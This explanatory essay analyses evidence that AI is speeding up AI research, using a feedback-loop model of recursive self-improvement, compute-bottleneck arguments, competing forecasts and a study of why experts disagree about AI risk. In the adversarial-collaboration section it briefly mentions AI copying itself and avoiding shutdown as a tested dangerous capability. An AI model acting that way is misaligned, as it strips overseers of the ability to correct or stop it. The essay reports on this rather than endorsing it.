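An AI company doing research doesn't have to find customers for each new piece of code. A quick script that shows a training method to be useless is valuable even though nobody will run it again, and that benefit wouldn't show up in a count of releases. One good method can also improve every later model, whereas an app is only useful if people download it.

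How much researchers gain from trying more ideas depends on how unequal the ideas are in value. If their value follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. Ten times as many experiments would then make the best discovery only modestly better. But if a few ideas are worth many times more than the rest, as seems likely in AI research, trying ten times as many could improve it much more. The Anthropic researcher's reported large increase in ideas tried is therefore more significant than a similar increase in code would be at an ordinary software company.

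Review may also slow researchers less than it slows software teams. Researchers can often judge a new training method by measuring whether the model improves, while a software team may need someone to read the code and decide whether customers will like the result. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can relieve bottlenecks as long as the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Choosing the next experiment depends heavily on both, so AI may not relieve that bottleneck.

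Limited compute is the main reason to expect the opposite. A programmer can usually test a change in minutes, but an AI researcher may have to wait days for a training run on chips that colleagues also want. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered how much faster progress would be with abundant AI labour. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so a lot more thinking would not speed up progress enormously.

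Better thinking could still partly make up for limited compute, for instance by helping researchers choose more informative experiments or catch mistakes before a run begins. If a third of a company's experiments fail because of avoidable mistakes, catching all of those mistakes in advance would yield 50% more useful results from the same chips, whereas an AI that only wrote the code for each experiment faster would lengthen the queue for those chips.

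## From faster research to recursive self-improvement

Better models make researchers more productive, which lets them build still better models sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, and the process can run short of something AI doesn't supply, such as chips.

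### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Higher ECI scores give a company more research labour, because better models do more of the work.
2. More labour gives more total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More effort gives higher ECI scores.

For an intelligence explosion, the whole loop must be strong enough that progress keeps getting faster even with a fixed amount of compute.

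METR's study changed Davidson's mind most about how much labour better models supply. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of progress and its quality-adjusted research labour grew far more than he would have expected from such a rise.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour helps without extra compute. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled although its training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the most extreme view, that more labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, that compute eventually limits progress to several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test that view. In a first version of the essay, six days earlier, he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views that some economists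 hold. The later, softer wording seems right, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, while this stage depends on compute for experiments.

Davidson also thinks research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had assumed. Part of the speed-up in late 2025 apparently came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

Sceptics who doubt that AI drove the recent speed-up still have to explain it. If the company's other research inputs grew at their usual rate, each unit of research must have produced more progress than before. That also makes an explosion more likely once AI does the research. The revised essay, unlike the first version, allows an exception if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly.

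Catching up with a rival would also be a partial exception. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted a training advance late, Anthropic gained a lot from little research because OpenAI had already done much of it. A company can do this only once for each advance, and an AI working at the frontier would have nobody to copy. A sceptic who accepts this explanation should still raise their estimate of what research effort achieves, but by less than Davidson suggests.

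Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". He is more confident that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. In the first version, he estimated the resulting speed-up at two to three times even without an explosion.

### A condition for lasting acceleration

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" so differently that the paper avoids it as a technical term, as two of its nine authors explain in a July note for METR (2026). They ask instead when acceleration would sustain itself, with human labour and compute held fixed. A simplified version of their model uses these quantities:

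| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency |
| *g* | Growth rate of *A* |
| *T*, *E* | Training compute and experiment compute, both fixed |
| *C* | Capability, in ECI points |
| *L* | Research labour from people and AI, adjusted for quality |
| *R* | Total research effort |
| *u* | Proportional increase in labour from one more ECI point |
| *w* | Weight of labour in research effort, from 0 to 1 |
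| *k* | ECI points gained when effective compute, *A* × *T*, grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7 |
| *d* | Percentage increase in effort needed to keep *g* constant when *A* rises by 1% |

With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", Davidson's stages become

*L* ∝ *e*<sup>*uC*</sup>

*R* ∝ *L*<sup>*w*</sup> × *E*<sup>1−*w*</sup>

*g* ∝ *R* / *A*<sup>*d*</sup>, with *C* = *k* ln(*A* × *T*) + a constant

Since compute is fixed, only *A* can raise capability. Substituting the last equation into the first gives *L* ∝ *A*<sup>*ku*</sup>. Research effort is then proportional to *A*<sup>*kuw*</sup>, and the growth rate is

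*g* ∝ *A*<sup>*kuw* − *d*</sup>

The growth rate therefore keeps rising only if

*k* × *u* × *w* > *d*

When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the better AI they produce adds *kuw*% to research effort, but keeping up the pace takes *d*% more effort. Progress accelerates if *kuw* is greater than *d*.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *k* at 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes *d* equal to 1. For the condition to hold, each ECI point must then add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

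They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when coding agents offered no clear benefit. If those 16 points produced the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point multiplied productivity by about 1.09. This estimate overstates the loop's strength, because the survey probably overstated the uplift and labour is only part of research effort.

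The first two cases fall on either side of the condition. Both assume that compute imposes no bottleneck, so *w* is 1, and that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. If each ECI point adds 9% to labour, *kuw* is 0.59 and each doubling takes a third longer than the one before. If each point adds 20%, *kuw* is 1.3 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. The third case below keeps the 20% gain but gives labour a weight of one half.

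| Gain in labour per ECI point | Weight on labour | *kuw* | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 0.59 | 6, 8.0, 10.7, 14.2, 19.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.30 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 6, 7.6, 9.7, 12.4, 15.8 |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each cycle of the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. That is hard to imagine while companies need weeks or months to train a model. Progress could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

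### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle the matter

A company can double its pace without meeting the condition, because its compute and staff are not really fixed. Suppose that training compute, experiment compute and staff all triple every year, and that *d* is 1. Without help from AI, efficiency also triples every year. With a feedback loop where *kuw* is 0.5, half the required strength, efficiency growth rises to 27-fold a year and stays there. Because compute is still tripling, this exactly doubles the overall pace. If the company stopped adding compute and staff, progress would slow.

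METR's finding is therefore about what one would expect from a feedback loop at half strength, but the early part of an intelligence explosion might look the same. Scores over the next year would help distinguish the two, since the pace of improvement should level off if the loop is at half strength and keep rising if an explosion has begun.

Even Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift doesn't clearly put Anthropic above the threshold. If uplift rose from 1.25 to 10 over two years' worth of ordinary progress, or 28 points at the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models, then labour grew by about 8% a point. That is roughly half the required rate, even if compute is no constraint.

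But the threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, *d* would fall to 0.48 and the threshold to about 7% per point, so the 9% estimate would meet the condition. Effort may also have grown much faster than they assume. They cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, *d* would be 2 and the threshold would be 31%.

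The July note calls the calibration "very loose". It finds no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The compute bottleneck debate

The third case in the table shows that a compute bottleneck can turn acceleration into slowdown even when AI helps researchers just as much. At a weight of one half, each ECI point has to add about 31% to labour instead of 15%.

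Labour's weight might be even lower. In the economists' model, a company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it among inputs in proportion to their weights. The economists cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is also a third, each ECI point must add 46% to labour. The 2024 estimate predates coding agents, though, and running more of them shifts spending towards AI labour.

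OpenAI evidently considers experiments very valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of its research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. This doesn't show how badly researchers would do with fewer chips, because companies may run wasteful experiments when they have plenty of chips and choose more carefully when they don't.

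*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how AI companies' use of labour and compute changes with their relative prices. If companies readily replace one with the other when prices change, a shortage of compute is less serious. The results were inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill therefore call for trials in which a company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers, more compute or both, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

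A bottleneck may also tighten gradually. Suppose that unlimited labour could raise research effort to at most ten times today's level, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Labour's weight starts at 0.9 and falls as labour becomes more plentiful. If each ECI point adds 20% to labour and *d* is 1, progress accelerates at first. But because ideas keep getting harder to find, the pace peaks at only about 7% above its starting level, when labour has grown 2.7-fold. In this example, the tenfold ceiling prevents almost all of the acceleration.

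The same thing can happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If two necessary processes each use half of a company's training compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as when engineers make code run faster on existing chips. Code that already reaches half of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast.

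Compute can grow, however. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, and the economists think this alone could make a company's progress accelerate. This process is slower than improving software because it requires building chips and data centres. It may also be limited by power, capital or political support. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

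### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures imply the same factor. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.2 times the original, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Splitting the increase on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, which also rounds to 1.7.

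The forecasters estimate that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, which would reach the same multiple in about spring 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

Their main forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, there would be AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything.

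They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
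| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI automates research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method works only if the recent pace continues, but the pace doesn't have to accelerate further. So the method would still work if something other than AI caused the speed-up, as long as that cause lasts. Gains in research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, would also have to keep up with gains in benchmark scores.

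The earliest date depends much more on METR's estimate of AI's share. The project's model simulates many futures, and the forecasters discarded those that didn't match METR's figures. In the remaining futures, AI typically has better research taste in September 2026, about equal to a median human researcher's. These futures also include the further speed-up from automation. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of those futures.

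Filtering works well if the model is sound and the forecasters were only unsure which of its settings were right, but it is less reliable if the model is wrong in a way that no setting can fix. If only 40 of 1,000 simulated futures match what happened, the forecast comes from those 40, which may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's failure but couldn't settle on one. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

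The methods also share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's scores, its staff's estimates of their own productivity or its account of how much research it has automated, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. At the low end of METR's range, AI's multiple would be only about 1.2. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a different simplification of the same project's model in February and predicted a much later date, with 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Most of the evidence of Anthropic's acceleration did not yet exist then.

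### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects it to progress very rapidly compared with nearly any other technology. He argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, so even fully autonomous AI research wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion.

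He uses the economists' model, but with their own figures of 9% and 15%, the gap is less than twofold. Fairly ordinary assumptions can produce a gap as large as his. If labour's weight is one half and AI has only doubled labour over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the loop is about seven times too weak. A doubling is the top of the range for value in METR's May survey.

According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Naam expects diminishing returns, so that each gain in capability speeds up research by less and faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress had accelerated. Smith adds a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated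 but that each further gain costs more than the last.

Running many AI agents in parallel is one possible way around these limits. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that this would help as much as its supporters expect, and Kwa's distinction between serial and parallel uplift gives that doubt some support.

METR's study has since weakened Naam's point about acceleration, at least for Anthropic. The increasing work needed for each gain doesn't refute an explosion either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can still accelerate in calendar time if the amount of work people and machines can do grows faster. In the model, this is the difference between *d* being positive, which almost everyone accepts, and *d* being greater than *kuw*.

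The best reply to Naam is that the loop may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a sharp recent rise. If each of the first eight points added 3% to productivity and each of the last eight added about 15%, productivity would still rise roughly fourfold in total, but the latest models would be close to the threshold. A gap of five to ten times would take longer to close. The gain per point could also fall again once AI has taken over the parts of research that suit it best.

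### Salvaggio's objection to the word "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is supposed to be. An AI that improves on its own must have some signal of what counts as an improvement, and must be able to change that signal when it stops being useful. At present, people do much of the work of choosing and changing that signal. Salvaggio argues that companies have had the most success with tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that better scores on those tasks don't show that AI can direct its own development.

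Running many agents may not help, because they are copies that share the same training. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own speaker, which soon produces nothing but noise. He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design, run and assess their own experiments, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but otherwise failed badly. They didn't learn from feedback or start again when an approach was clearly failing.

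Part of this objection is only about the term "recursive self-improvement". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any one AI rewriting itself. Davidson's loop works this way too. Even if Anthropic's researchers kept choosing every experiment, better AI could still help them build its successor faster.

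The part about judgement is harder to answer by changing the definition. If choosing experiments and interpreting results takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, AI can make them at most ten times as productive. Cotra already puts the uplift at about ten, which would mean that either this limit is close or judgement takes less than a tenth of their time.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can learn much of this judgement too, because AI research has good tests of its own. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which researchers can measure exactly. They could also test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models,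 for translation, but it also works for images and much else. Patel expects research AI to produce as much progress in a single year as there is between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

As Smith reports, Patel's main precedent is mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, replies that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't game. A proof is correct or not, but a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at choosing research projects. The failures in the NeurIPS study are evidence that this gap still mattered in the summer of 2026, though later models may do better.

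Cunningham and colleagues allow for an outcome between these positions, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks that are easy to check while its other abilities lag behind. Such progress could produce remarkable mathematics and much more efficient algorithms without automating most jobs. It could also spread to other abilities if an AI trying to improve a narrow measure happened to find a much better way of learning.

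These writers diverge at different points in the argument, and some of them give no date.

| Author | Where they diverge | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Take METR's figures largely at face value and extend recent trends | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |
| Cotra | Extrapolates on the assumption that acceleration compounds | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
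| Patel | Thinks AI research is checkable enough for AI to master it | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Davidson | Doubts that extra labour can keep making up for scarce compute | Full automation sooner than he had expected; an explosion could go either way |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Estimate that each ECI point adds too little research effort, but that the gain is rising | No date; self-sustaining acceleration possible in the near future |
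| Naam | Thinks the whole loop is five to ten times too weak | Very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion soon |
| Salvaggio | Doubts that success on checkable tasks extends to directing research | No date |

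## How prior beliefs shape the reading of new evidence

The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates substantially after METR's study, but Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind. He already expected AI to be speeding up research and was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected this too. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who made a major update was probably right to, but must have been mistaken before.

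Having to change one's mind a good deal doesn't show that the earlier estimate was unreasonable. Someone who reasonably gives each of five unrelated outcomes a 20% chance should expect about one of them to happen, and will have to revise that estimate sharply when it does. How far a person should move depends on where they started and on how well each competing explanation predicted the new evidence.

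### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that AI drives most of Anthropic's acceleration, and some new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

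| Reader | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 4 | 80% |
| Doubtful | 5% | 4 | 17% |
| Already convinced | 95% | 4 | 99% |
| Undecided, but thinks a rival cause predicts the evidence equally well | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Undecided, but only half trusts the source | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |

The undecided and doubtful readers agree about the evidence and do the arithmetic correctly, yet the gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 63. More evidence would eventually close the gap. Three independent pieces of the same strength would take the doubtful reader to 77% and the undecided one to 98%. But independent evidence is hard to get when the benchmark scores, the Slack polls and the staff interviews all come from one company. If enthusiasm among Anthropic's staff affected both the polls and the interviews, the interviews would add little to the polls.

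People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio, because "AI doesn't drive the acceleration" covers several possibilities. Suppose Anthropic's scores had an 80% chance of looking as they do if AI drove the acceleration, the same chance if Anthropic had adopted a training advance late, and almost no chance otherwise. A reader who thinks late adoption makes up a quarter of the non-AI possibilities gets a likelihood ratio of 4. If it makes up half of them, the ratio is 2. If it is the only serious alternative, the ratio is 1 and the scores shouldn't change the reader's view. That reader needs evidence that would look different under the two causes, such as whether Anthropic's rivals also speed up once they have equally good models.

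Trust in the source also changes the ratio. The last reader in the table thinks there is a 50% chance that the study would have concluded that AI was the cause whatever the truth was. A sound study would have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion when AI is the cause and a 20% chance when it isn't. Including the 50% chance that the study is unsound raises these figures to 90% and 60%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5.

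Distrust can then compound. If both readers started with 50% trust in the study, its unwelcome conclusion should cut the doubtful reader's trust to about 19%, because an unsound study now seems the likelier explanation. The convinced reader's trust would fall only to about 44%. The next study from the same source would therefore move the doubtful reader even less, although neither reader has reasoned badly.

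### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot knowingly disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states these conditions. They must revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and must have started with the same priors, which are the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

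Under these conditions, people can learn about each other's evidence from each other's opinions. Suppose two researchers start out giving a claim a 50% probability. One sees private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 80%. The other sees independent evidence with a ratio of one half and moves to 33%. Once they tell each other their new probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both multiply 4 by one half, get odds of 2 to 1 and settle on 67%, without showing each other any data.

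The theorem doesn't apply to METR's study, partly because outsiders don't share METR's priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors especially problematic. METR also published rough judgements that its team didn't all share, rather than each member's exact probabilities. And METR's critics mostly learn its opinion without METR responding to theirs, so these opinions don't become common knowledge. If the theorem did apply, Anthropic's redactions would matter much less, because an outsider who shared METR's priors could adopt METR's probability, which would already reflect the redacted evidence.

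The conditions evidently did not hold even within METR, whose team members disagreed about the factor of two after seeing the same material. They may have started from different assumptions, lacked the time to talk through every difference, or fallen short of perfect Bayesian reasoning, as everyone does.

### An attempt to bring two sides together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 to test how far discussion could narrow a disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

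The eleven sceptical participants included nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers might change someone's mind, and made forecasts on the best of them.

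The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap closed by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's odds were still 208 times the sceptics', down from 333 times. Discussion did not account for all of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was growing after the release of GPT-4.

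Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise most of the other's arguments well. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed one revealing omission. The concerned group's list included the argument that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned side, though their own case began with the claim that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each group treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to explain how a long chain of unlikely events would happen.

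No short-term question explained much of the disagreement. One of those that explained the most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would reduce a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. The table gives the median forecasts for that question and three others.

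| Question, for 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds such capabilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
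| AI solves novel maths problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

A finding by METR would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but they thought there was only a 1% chance of that finding. Their low starting estimate also limited how much they could expect it to change. To be consistent, a person's current estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%.

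The maths question shows that even dramatic progress may do little to settle an argument. The sceptics thought a yes was more likely than the concerned group did. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the answer is very probably yes, but according to their own forecasts, neither group should have changed its views much.

The groups came much closer to agreement over longer periods and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes, such as a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Both also expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed widely about what would follow and when. The concerned group's median date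 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

This study was small, its participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and it concerned an event that may be decades away. Disputes about the pace of AI progress should be easier to resolve, because new models provide evidence every few months. Unfortunately, much of that evidence will resemble the maths question.

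### Later work

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the study published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Small changes in belief seem to be normal in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% described something more complicated, such as learning when each side's theory held. Participants rarely gave up their original theory.

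Some disagreements may also be about more than facts. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Experts can use a new benchmark score to correct a factual premise, but not to settle what "recursive self-improvement" should mean.

The forecasting tournament that preceded the collaboration now provides a partial check on both camps. Its superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, with superforecasters giving only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that had happened by then. These underestimates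 are a good reason to distrust priors that rule out fast progress in AI capabilities. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, which most of the sceptics' arguments concerned.

### Two frameworks

People who extrapolate trends in AI capability treat a new score as strong evidence if it departs from the trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. By early March, she had concluded from METR's twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, even though METR's estimate was uncertain.

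In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still took years. They would then ask how to speed up the trials. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and the view that existing institutions should stay as they are.

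Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply a small effect. A doubling of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks is compatible with both this framework and trend extrapolation, so it shouldn't move anyone far from one towards the other.

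The frameworks conflict over AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and they object that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks that are easy to check. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading AI agents had written. This result resembles that of the NeurIPS study Salvaggio cites, and both may come from the same experiment, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence.

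Kapoor and Narayanan also ask for more documentation than companies usually give. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. With three colleagues, they examined the announcement in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. They noted that the prompt had grown to thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents had copied existing systems. They still accepted that the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck. Someone extrapolating trends would probably consider that the most important result.

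Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. An April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, suggests that it is possible with some effort. The two agreed on many facts, including that agents of the time were too unreliable for tasks such as shopping, that benchmarks didn't capture this well, and that AI companies hoped to train general systems mostly on code, games and simulations. Both also expected that companies would eventually be unable to compete without AI.

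Narayanan thought AI would have to learn much of its real-world skill inside real organisations, which would limit how fast it could improve. Cotra thought training on easily collected data might carry over to real-world work. Millions of attempts at video games, for instance, might reduce the examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She was also asking where the first explosive consequences might occur, while he was thinking about how long the rest of the world would take to change. Both could be right if AI transformed research inside one company in 2027 and most hospitals in the 2040s.

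Narayanan named evidence that would change his mind, such as an AI learning a real-world skill almost entirely in a lab, or an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was slow and expensive.

| Evidence | Trend extrapolation | Narayanan and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on tasks a computer can check | Strong, if well above the trend | Weak, because they already expect fast progress there |
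| Good open-ended research by agents | Expected to follow from rising capability | Strong |
| AI leading teams and handling large sums inside AI companies | Strong | Strong |

Cotra proposed the evidence in the last row when she asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see inside AI companies and found them rapidly handing broad authority to AI. He replied that this would be "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views". METR's study at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to checking for this. It found a large effect on the pace of research, but people were still making the most important contributions to training. By Narayanan's standard, these findings should probably change his views somewhat.

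### Motives and social circles

There is little direct evidence on whether employment or funding changes people's judgement of AI progress. Even a strong correlation between employers and opinions would be hard to interpret, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take jobs studying its risks.

The evidence on social circles is somewhat better. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether people it respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information, although they don't rule out a wish to fit in. If each group waits for its own experts to change their minds, the disagreement may last a long time. The institute also noticed that sceptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question, but with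 22 people this could easily be chance.

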